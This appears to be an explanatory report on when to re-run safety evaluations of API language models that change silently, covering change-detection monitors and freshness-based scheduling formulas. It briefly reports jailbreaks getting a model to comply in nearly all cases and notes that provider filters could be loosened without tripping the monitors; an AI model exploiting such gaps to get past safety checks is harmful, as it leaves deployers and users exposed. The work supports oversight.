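# When to Re-run Safety Evaluations on API Models That Change Without Notice

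## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to go out of date?

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how often the model does things its developer or users want to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack. Outside evaluators usually reach commercial models through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives text from a customer's program and returns the model's reply. Because the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can retrain it, replace it or put a new filter in front of it while customers keep calling it by the same name. After such a change, the published test results describe a system that customers are no longer using.

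Repeating the tests solves the problem for a while, but each repetition takes money and staff time, and there are many models. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose which models to retest and when. Search engines face a similar choice because they store copies of web pages that change without warning and cannot revisit every page constantly. The mathematics they use to schedule those visits applies fairly well to model evaluation. Nobody appears to have published this application, so the worked figures for API models are original calculations.

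### A score from May and a model from August

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported safety results on 11 May for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested over the company's own API. The model refused every direct harmful request. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, it complied in 98 to 100% of cases.

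On 13 August DeepSeek replaced the model with a new version and told its customers, "Model names remain unchanged" (DeepSeek, 2026). That day's entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives scores on ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and agent work, but none for refusals or jailbreaks.

Suppose that in October a company wants to build a customer service tool on this model. It reads that the model refuses all direct harmful requests, so it decides not to add its own filter. The company is relying on a measurement of the version that DeepSeek replaced in August. The new version may be safer or less safe, and the company can't tell which from the May figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the model in April 2026, and its results have the same limitation. DeepSeek released the earlier version's weights (the numbers set in training that determine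 the model's behaviour), so both evaluations are still relevant to any copy of that version that someone else runs.

An old score can be too high or too low for the current model. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on a set of sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

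In such cases, an evaluator tests an *endpoint*, which is one model name served by one provider over an API. The definition includes the provider because the same model can behave differently on different providers' services. For example, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default on its GPT-5 endpoints, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. Results can also differ by access route. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that, with web search off, ChatGPT's chat page answered the same benchmark questions less accurately than OpenAI's API did.

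Some model names are *aliases*, whose underlying model the provider may replace. Others are *snapshots*, which are meant to denote one fixed version. For example, deepseek-v4-pro is an alias, and TechNode found that DeepSeek's documentation listed the version behind it under a snapshot name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. A provider can even point an alias to a different generation of model. DeepSeek retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash in July 2026, then retired it in September and temporarily sent requests for the old name to its successor, V4.1 Flash.

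DeepSeek announced all of these changes. A *silent update* is a change to a served model, or to the system around it, that alters behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. An evaluation goes out of date in the same way whether or not there is an announcement, but after a silent update nobody outside the company knows that it has happened. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that silent updates can break safety constraints on which a deployer's application depends. (A deployer is anyone who builds a product or service on the model.)

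### What can change behind an unchanged name

The most obvious way to change a model is to retrain it, which alters its weights. Providers can also alter the weights without training by quantising them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision so that the model is cheaper to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider might also switch to a lighter model at busy hours, and that new hardware or serving software can shift outputs.

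Abraham and Bucknall call all changes to the weights model-layer changes and separate them from system-layer changes, which affect the components around the model. The simplest of these components is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool worse at coding, and the company withdrew it four days later. The weights and the API did not change during this time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Results from testing Claude Opus 4.6 over the API in March would therefore still have applied after this change, but results from the same tests run inside Claude Code would not. Changes to a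 system prompt can also cause more serious problems than worse coding. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X encountered a version of the chatbot Grok with a tampered or faulty system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

Many providers also run safety classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs. According to Anthropic's guide to its Claude Fable 5 model, the API returns a refusal with a category, such as "cyber", after a classifier block. A test suite that counts refusals will count these along with the model's own. If the provider makes the classifier stricter or more lenient, the score will change even though the model's weights are the same.

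Routing, the rule that decides which model handles a request, can interfere with an evaluation more directly. In Anthropic's apps, when the safeguards flag a request to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Safety tests consist largely of requests that look dangerous, so an evaluator could end up scoring a different model from the one named in the results. Providers can revise such rules quickly. Constellation Research reported that just after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic responded to complaints about this kind of switch by promising to make it visible to users.

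It is less clear which changes should count. Many system prompts contain today's date, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only that date changed some safety results, although it hardly affected refusals of harmless prompts. If a new date counted as a change, every evaluation would go out of date within a day. A similar problem arises when search engines track changes to web pages. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) ask whether a corrected typo or a new advertisement should count, and conclude that it depends on the use. For safety evaluation, a reasonable rule is to count lasting changes by the provider that affect behaviour, and to record the date as a test condition.

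An evaluator who wants a number for the size of a change can use one from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models. Write g(x) for the type of outcome that a version gives on prompt x, such as an answer or a refusal. The drift between version t and the next is then

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the probability that a randomly drawn prompt gets a different type of outcome. D does not register a change in what an answer contains if both versions answer.

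*RefusalBench* (2026), for example, tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research, running each prompt five times per version. Based on the majority outcome for each prompt, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, so D was 0. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, so D was 23/141, or about 0.16. Of those 23 prompts, 21 were benign.

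An evaluation of version 4.5 would thus have given the right refusal figures for 4.6 and the wrong ones for 4.7. An evaluation is *fresh* if the endpoint has not changed since the test, and *stale* if it has. A stale evaluation may still be accurate, but nobody can know that without testing again.

Even a second test may not settle whether a model has changed, because results vary from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times on the same unchanged model and found that the results varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. A new score is weak evidence of a change unless it differs from the old one by more than this variation.

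### Endpoints as web pages

A search engine answers queries from stored copies of web pages. A program called a crawler refreshes the copies by revisiting the pages, but its bandwidth limits how many visits it can make. In the standard model, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues extend, the goal is to maximise the share of requests answered from an up-to-date copy. Each part of this model has a counterpart in safety evaluation.

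| Web crawling | Safety evaluation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Endpoint | |
| Stored copy | Evaluation on file: the latest full result for the endpoint | |
| Edit to the page | Change to the endpoint | Δ, changes per year |
| Crawl | Full evaluation: one complete run of the test suite on one endpoint | ξ, runs per year on that endpoint |
| Bandwidth | Budget | R, runs per year on all endpoints together |
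| Request for the page | Occasion on which someone relies on the evaluation on file | μ, the endpoint's share of all requests |

The comparison between web crawling and safety evaluation is imperfect in two ways. A crawler can fetch a page and check whether it differs from the stored copy, while an evaluator gets a noisy score and may remain unsure whether the model has changed. A search engine also observes every request, whereas the publisher of a safety score rarely learns who has read and acted on it.

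The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a *request*. One option is to count user queries, on the view that everyone who prompts the model relies on it being as safe as the last test indicated. Another is to count deployers' decisions, such as adopting a model or renewing a contract. Government purchasing involves such decisions, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre has agreed to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for a federal service called USAi.

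The two counts can give very different weights. For example, an evaluator might have two endpoints, the first handling 90 million queries a day and the second 10 million. Over the year, 20 organisations will decide whether to adopt the first and 60 whether to adopt the second. The weights μ are 0.9 and 0.1 if the evaluator counts queries, but 0.25 and 0.75 if it counts decisions, and a schedule based on decisions would prioritise the second endpoint. An evaluator can also set the weights by judgement, for example by giving more to endpoints where a failure would do more harm. There is no formula for choosing between these options, and the evaluator should choose before calculating a schedule.

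### How fast an evaluation ages

An outside evaluator does not know when the next change will come, so the crawling model represents changes as a *Poisson process*, the simplest description of events that happen at a steady average rate but at unpredictable moments. The process has one parameter, the change rate Δ. In any very short time h, a change occurs with probability of about Δh, whatever happened earlier.

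That assumption is enough to give the probability that an evaluation of age t is still fresh. Divide the time since the test into n equal pieces, each of length t/n. One piece passes without a change with probability of about 1 − Δt/n. The pieces are independent of one another, so all n pass without a change with probability of about (1 − Δt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter and n grows, this expression approaches

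P(fresh at age t) = exp(−Δt).

Suppose an endpoint changes 0.86 times a year on average, close to the rates that Chauvin and colleagues recorded at the hosting companies Nebius and Chutes. The probability that its evaluation is still fresh after six months is exp(−0.86 × 0.5), or about 0.65. That probability is 0.93 after one month, 0.42 after a year and 0.18 after two years. The evaluation is more likely stale than fresh once it is ten months old. The average wait for a change is longer, at 1/0.86 years or about 14 months, because a few very long waits raise the average.

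The assumption also implies that the process is memoryless. If an endpoint has gone a time s without changing, the probability that it lasts a further time t is exp(−Δ(s+t)) / exp(−Δs) = exp(−Δt). An endpoint that has been stable for a year is no more likely to change today than one that changed yesterday. This is doubtful for a company with a release calendar, but it makes the calculations far simpler, because the evaluator needs to track only the time since the last test.

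Independent Poisson processes also combine into a single Poisson process whose rate is the sum of their rates. Suppose a provider changes an endpoint's weights 0.3 times a year on average, its system prompt 0.36 times and its classifiers 0.2 times, each as an independent Poisson process. All changes together then form a Poisson process with a rate of 0.86 a year, and the evaluator can use that one number without knowing which layer will change next.

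Splitting is the reverse operation. If each change independently has probability p of being of a certain kind, changes of that kind form a Poisson process with rate pΔ, the rest form another with rate (1 − p)Δ, and the two processes are independent. An evaluator who believes that only half of all changes affect safety behaviour can use a rate of 0.43 instead of 0.86, and the six-month-old evaluation then still holds with probability 0.81. Busa-Fekete and colleagues split the stream the same way to separate changes that produce an outside signal from those that do not.

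The standard model also treats requests as a Poisson process, independent of the changes, so requests are spread evenly over time. Over the long run, an evaluation that is fresh for 70% of the year is therefore fresh for 70% of the people who rely on it, and a schedule that maximises fresh time, weighted by μ, also maximises the number of requests that get a fresh result. If people consult an evaluation mostly around the time of an update, the share of time it is fresh no longer equals the share of people who get a fresh result.

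The model also requires changes to be separate, dated events. This matches current practice as described in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), where developers freeze an AI model before they test and release it, and an evaluation remains valid until the next update. If an AI model kept learning from its users, its test results would gradually become outdated, with no single expiry date.

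The value exp(−Δt) is also correct only for someone who has heard nothing about the endpoint since the test. For anyone who read DeepSeek's change log on 14 August, the probability that the May results for deepseek-v4-pro were still fresh was zero.

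## How often do API models change without notice?

To use the formula exp(−Δt), an evaluator needs a value for the change rate Δ. Change logs cover announced updates but not silent ones, so someone has to call the endpoint regularly and compare its outputs over time. Until recently, this cost too much to do widely. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared ChatGPT's March and June 2023 versions, but their comparison doesn't give a rate of change because OpenAI openly labelled those versions as different.

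Most of the usable field data comes from two cheap *change tests* from research led by Timothée Chauvin at the University of Rennes. A change test is a statistical test of whether an endpoint's outputs have changed, and it does not measure safety.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. In log probability tracking, the monitor sends the letter "x", requests a one-token reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

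These numbers fluctuate even when the provider has changed nothing. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The monitor therefore collects several replies from an earlier period and several from a later one, and averages each token's log probability within each period. If ā_i is the earlier average for token i, b̄_i is the later one, and n is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

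S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|.

Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in the earlier period and −0.80 and −1.00 in the later one. Then S = (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is large. The monitor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and computes S for each split. If the endpoint has not changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real S should be typical of the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

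Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how accurately different methods detect model changes. They made 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models by training them further for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to the weights, or deleting some of them. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

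Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer samples of text. Its lead over the algebra questions is within the statistical uncertainty, but it is much cheaper. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and changes the model's weights very little.

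The method's main limit is that many endpoints don't return the log probabilities it needs. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, 710 answered and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method harder to use, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter. One-token requests still worked on OpenAI's own API.

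### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the model's reply. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

The test depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Take a prompt with only two plausible first tokens, and let d be the gap between the scores that the model assigns them. At temperature T, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

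p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

With a tie, d = 0 and p = 1/2, so repeated requests return a mixture of the two tokens. If an update shifts the gap by 0.05, then at T = 0.01, p rises to 1/(1 + exp(−5)), or about 0.993, and the endpoint returns the same token nearly every time. On a prompt where the gap was already 1, the same update leaves p indistinguishable from 1, and the replies do not change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the noise if tokens tie, and vanishes if one token leads.

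Computers round the scores, and the arithmetic varies slightly from run to run, so near-ties behave like exact ties, which should otherwise be very rare. To find tie prompts, the monitor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different replies. Finding each one takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. The monitor then picks five, samples each 50 times as a reference, and samples each three times at every later check.

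With only three samples, an unchanged endpoint that has two equally likely replies still gives the same reply all three times a quarter of the time, since 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The method therefore averages over the five prompts, and in the field the researchers also waited for a shift to last several days.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

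The researchers found usable tie prompts on 102 of 131 endpoints, or 78%. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models. The method also fails where a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the monitor cannot read the first token. This happened with two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock.

### What the monitors counted

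For the log probability study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour over more than four months in 2025. They monitored some endpoints for only part of that time, so the observations total 42.8 endpoint-years, or less than three months per endpoint on average.

The researchers had no way to know when changes had really happened, so they set a strict rule. Each hour, they computed S for two adjacent windows of 24 samples, roughly one day against the next. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

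This rule identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The counts and rates below come from Chauvin and colleagues, and the 95% intervals were calculated for this report.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes | Changes a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
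| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.02 to 5.1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | up to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | up to 30 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The intervals come from modeling the changes as a Poisson process. If the expected number of changes were 26, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 37 or more, and if it were 51, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 37 or fewer. Dividing 26 and 51 by 42.8 endpoint-years gives bounds of 0.6 and 1.2 changes per endpoint per year.

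For a provider with no detected changes, the upper limit is the rate of change at which there would be a 5% probability of detecting none. For OpenAI, exp(−6.9Δ) = 0.05 gives Δ = 3.0/6.9, or about 0.4 a year. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with each endpoint changing about once every two and a half years. DeepSeek's result provides almost no information because it covers only about five weeks on one endpoint.

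All these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because one decision by a provider can affect several endpoints at once. For example, two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

Chance explains only part of the differences between providers. OpenAI's endpoints had no observed changes. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would have been 0.3%. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell access to closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1. Evaluators should start from a rate below 0.86 if they mostly test closed models, and above it if they test open-weight models on hosting services.

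It is also unclear how many of the 37 changes were silent. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Why the second count is higher

In the B3IT field study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. That is 8 changes in 3.3 endpoint-years (53 × 23/365), or 2.4 per endpoint per year, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.7. The interval barely overlaps with the range of 0.6 to 1.2 from log probability tracking.

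The choice of endpoints explains some of the gap. The B3IT study selected from the cheapest endpoints for each model and provider, which are largely open-weight models on hosting services. A rate of 2.4 a year is less surprising when compared with the 1.1 that log probability tracking found outside OpenAI, xAI and Azure.

The detection thresholds also differ. The log probability rule excluded any shift in S below 1.0, even if it was statistically clear, while a tie prompt can stop alternating after a much smaller shift. B3IT may therefore be counting changes that the log probability rule excluded.

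The study was short, which could make the rate too low or too high. The researchers counted a change only if the replies had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after it. A change in the first or last four days of the study could not qualify, so the usable window was closer to 15 days, which raises the simple rate from 2.4 to 3.7 a year. But the study also happened to cover a busy period. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. The researchers suspect that two more of the eight changes, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, were part of a wider replacement of an old DeepSeek model at about the same time. Without those three changes, the simple rate falls from 2.4 to 1.5 a year.

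Together AI had announced the Mistral redirect in its change log, so at least one of the eight changes was not silent. Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the monitoring continues and that a website with live results is in preparation. Monitoring for longer would help more than refining the test further, because eight changes are too few to tell whether the underlying rate is high or the month had unusually many changes.

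### An alias with ten versions

Many names in the monitoring data, such as deepseek-chat-v3-0324, refer to one particular model. The model an alias refers to can change much more often. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. This was the standard name for DeepSeek's chat model before the V4 series.

DeepSeek's change log dates the first of the ten releases, V2-0517, to 17 May 2024 and the last, V3.2, to 1 December 2025. The nine gaps between releases average 63 days, or 5.8 changes a year. At that rate, the probability that a six-month-old evaluation is still fresh is exp(−5.8 × 0.5), or about 6%, compared with 65% for an endpoint that changes 0.86 times a year.

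The gaps between changes were also very uneven. V3-0324 stayed in place for 150 days, from March to August 2025. V3.1-Terminus arrived on 22 September 2025 and V3.2-Exp replaced it a week later, so an evaluator who started a thorough test on release day might have published the results after the model was replaced. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

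DeepSeek documented each of these releases, so an evaluator could find them for free in the log. For an alias like this one, that history is a better starting point for Δ than an average over other companies' endpoints.

### Do OpenAI's snapshots stay the same?

Newer evidence suggests that OpenAI's dated snapshots do sometimes change, although the monitoring data recorded no changes for OpenAI. It is hard to estimate a rate from this newer evidence.

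Until recently, OpenAI returned a code called system_fingerprint with its replies, which was meant to identify the configuration that produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, using the same prompt and settings every time. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes (163 for the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14), and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's replies.

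Customers' requests evidently go to many different configurations, and the set keeps changing. But the codes do not show whether the outputs differ in ways that matter. An evaluator who counted every new code as a change would have to consider each OpenAI evaluation out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides more direct evidence of changed behaviour in the same GPT-4.1 snapshot. It tested the model as a venture capital investor in September 2025 and again in September 2026. In each round, the model considered the same startup pitch 5,400 times, with varying founder names and universities. The prompts were byte-identical between rounds.

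In 2025 the model offered founders with French names more money than founders with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later that difference had disappeared. The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Across all nine effects Facchini measured, the pattern changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). A repeat five weeks after the second round showed no detectable change.

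The evidence is limited because no single effect passed the strictest statistical test and the 2025 replies include no record of which version produced them. The result also doesn't contradict the monitoring data, which ended in December 2025 for OpenAI. At 0.4 changes a year, the highest rate consistent with observing zero changes, an endpoint has about a one in three chance of changing at least once in a year.

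Facchini's study also shows that an evaluation can lose its use when the tested model is no longer available. Of the four models tested in 2025, only the GPT-4.1 snapshot was still available by the same route a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini used. Google released gemini-3.7-flash in August 2026 and, eight weeks after releasing it, began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash in October.

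Some changes may be too slow for the monitors to detect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found that only 8 kept a stable length. Answers from the snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview became 4% shorter each month for six and a half months. The analysis controlled for prompt length and whether prompts were in English, but users may have started asking different kinds of questions, so the trend doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything. If a model did drift like this, log probability tracking could easily miss it, because the field rule compares one day with the next and the daily shifts would be small.

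### How many of these changes affect safety?

Both of Chauvin's field studies count any sufficiently large change in outputs, and neither included safety tests before and after the changes. Some of the changes were probably harmless. In one case at Chutes, the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

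A change of hardware can have the same effect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such a switch gives no particular reason to expect the model to refuse fewer harmful requests.

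"Changes per year" can be the wrong measure for some endpoints. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues used the same monitor to track one version of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on several providers. The monitor detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint but raised an alert at nearly every check of DeepInfra's. An endpoint like DeepInfra's is better described as permanently variable than as changing several times a day, so an evaluator would do better to repeat the safety tests at different times and report the spread of results.

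Other changes did affect what models refuse or how they treat users. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model began to refuse two veterinary questions during the study, although its name had not changed. One measure of the model's bias halved over the same period while a related measure did not change, so a test suite that included only one of them could have missed the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, which OpenAI can point at updated versions. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

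These individual cases do not show what share of all changes affects safety. Nobody has yet measured that share, so an evaluator who reduces Δ to allow for it has to guess. Using the full 0.86 means assuming that every detected change matters, which leads to more testing than necessary if many of those changes are hardware switches.

Even the full 0.86 could be too low for an endpoint whose safety depends mainly on its filters, because both counts leave out changes that affect only the filters. The letter "x" will not trigger a safety classifier that blocks questions about weapons, or a rule that sends suspicious requests to another model. A provider could therefore loosen either one without changing the probabilities that log probability tracking records or breaking the ties that B3IT monitors.

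## What is the best schedule when no update signals arrive?

An evaluator who has a change rate for each endpoint can work out how often to evaluate it, even without hints from change logs or user complaints between evaluations. Researchers have solved this problem for web crawlers. *Optimal robot scheduling for web search engines* (Coffman, Liu and Weber, 1998) proved that a crawler should space its visits to a page evenly. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 1999) worked out how to divide visits among pages that change at different rates. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) found a fast method for very large collections of pages.

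### Average freshness under a regular schedule

Suppose an evaluator runs ξ full evaluations a year on one endpoint at equal intervals, so that the gap between them is 1/ξ years. At time t after an evaluation, the result is still fresh with probability exp(−Δt). Averaging this over the whole gap gives

F = ξ ∫ exp(−Δt) dt (from 0 to 1/ξ) = (ξ/Δ)(1 − exp(−Δ/ξ)).

It helps to write x = Δ/ξ, which is the expected number of changes between two evaluations. Then F = (1 − exp(−x))/x.

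If an evaluator tests an endpoint as often as it changes, x = 1 and average freshness is only 0.63. Some gaps between evaluations contain no change and others contain several, and after any change the result stays stale until the next evaluation. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that reaching 0.8 requires x to be below about 0.46. For an endpoint with 0.86 changes a year, the overall rate from log probability tracking, that means 1.9 evaluations a year. For an alias like deepseek-chat, with 5.8 changes a year, it means 12.5. Raising freshness from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly doubles the number of evaluations needed, to 4 a year for the first endpoint and 27 for the second.

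### Why the gaps should be equal

If an endpoint changes 2.2 times a year and is evaluated twice a year, average freshness is 0.61 when the evaluations are six months apart and 0.56 when the gaps alternate between three and nine months.

To see why, suppose we move the evaluation at the end of the three-month gap one day later. The short gap gains a day on which the result is still fresh with probability exp(−2.2 × 0.25) = 0.58. The long gap loses its last day, on which that probability is only exp(−2.2 × 0.75) = 0.19. Each one-day move increases the expected number of fresh days until the gaps are equal. This holds for any change rate, because exp(−Δt) falls with time.

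Cho and Garcia-Molina also compared regular visits with two less regular policies. At x = 1, a crawler that goes through its whole list in the same order each round has a freshness of 0.63. Freshness falls to 0.60 if the crawler shuffles the list each round, and to 0.50 if it picks a page at random for every visit. An evaluator who wants to make dates harder for providers to predict can therefore shuffle the order within each round and lose little freshness, but should not pick each endpoint at random.

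### Dividing a budget among endpoints

With several endpoints, the evaluator wants the rates ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on that maximise the weighted sum

Σ μᵢ (ξᵢ/Δᵢ)(1 − exp(−Δᵢ/ξᵢ)),

subject to the rates adding up to the budget R. The solution depends on what a small increase in ξ is worth on each endpoint. Differentiating one term with respect to ξ gives

μ[(1/Δ)(1 − exp(−x)) − (1/ξ) exp(−x)],

and since 1/ξ = x/Δ, this simplifies to

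(μ/Δ)(1 − exp(−x)(1 + x)).

This is the endpoint's marginal value. If two endpoints have different marginal values, the evaluator can raise total freshness by moving a little of the budget from the lower-value endpoint to the higher-value one. At the optimum no such move helps, so every endpoint that receives any evaluations has the same marginal value, Λ. Because the marginal value falls steadily as ξ rises, only one set of rates satisfies this condition and uses exactly the budget.

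In the formula, 1/Δ is the average time until an endpoint's next change, so μ/Δ is the maximum weighted freshness that one evaluation can be expected to add. The rest of the expression is the probability that the endpoint changes at least twice between evaluations. This probability is close to 0 when evaluations are frequent and close to 1 when they are rare.

In this example, an evaluator can run six evaluations a year across three equally weighted endpoints, which change at rates of 0.4, 2.2 and 6.3 times a year. The lowest rate is the upper limit for OpenAI's endpoints in the monitoring data, the middle one is the rate for Fireworks, and the highest is slightly above the rate for deepseek-chat. All figures for this fleet are original calculations.

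The evaluator can find the rates quickly by trial and error, although no simple formula gives them. With μ = 1/3, a first try of Λ = 0.04 gives 1.15, 2.20 and 2.31 evaluations a year when the condition is solved for each endpoint. These add up to about 5.7, which is below the budget of 6, so Λ must be a little lower. At Λ = 0.0378 the rates add up to 6.

| Changes a year | Optimal rate | Freshness | Equal rate | Freshness | Proportional rate | Freshness |
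|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.52 |
| Total rate, mean freshness | 6.0 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 0.52 |

The fastest-changing endpoint changes almost three times as often as the middle one but gets only about a tenth more evaluations. With a smaller budget it gets fewer than the middle one, and it gets none if the total budget is below about 2.8 evaluations a year. An evaluation of this endpoint stays fresh for only 58 days on average (365/6.3), so below that cut-off each evaluation adds more freshness when used on the other two. Just above the cut-off, nearly all the extra evaluations go to the fastest-changing endpoint. With a total budget of 3.6 evaluations a year it gets 0.84, while the other two get almost exactly what they got at 2.8.

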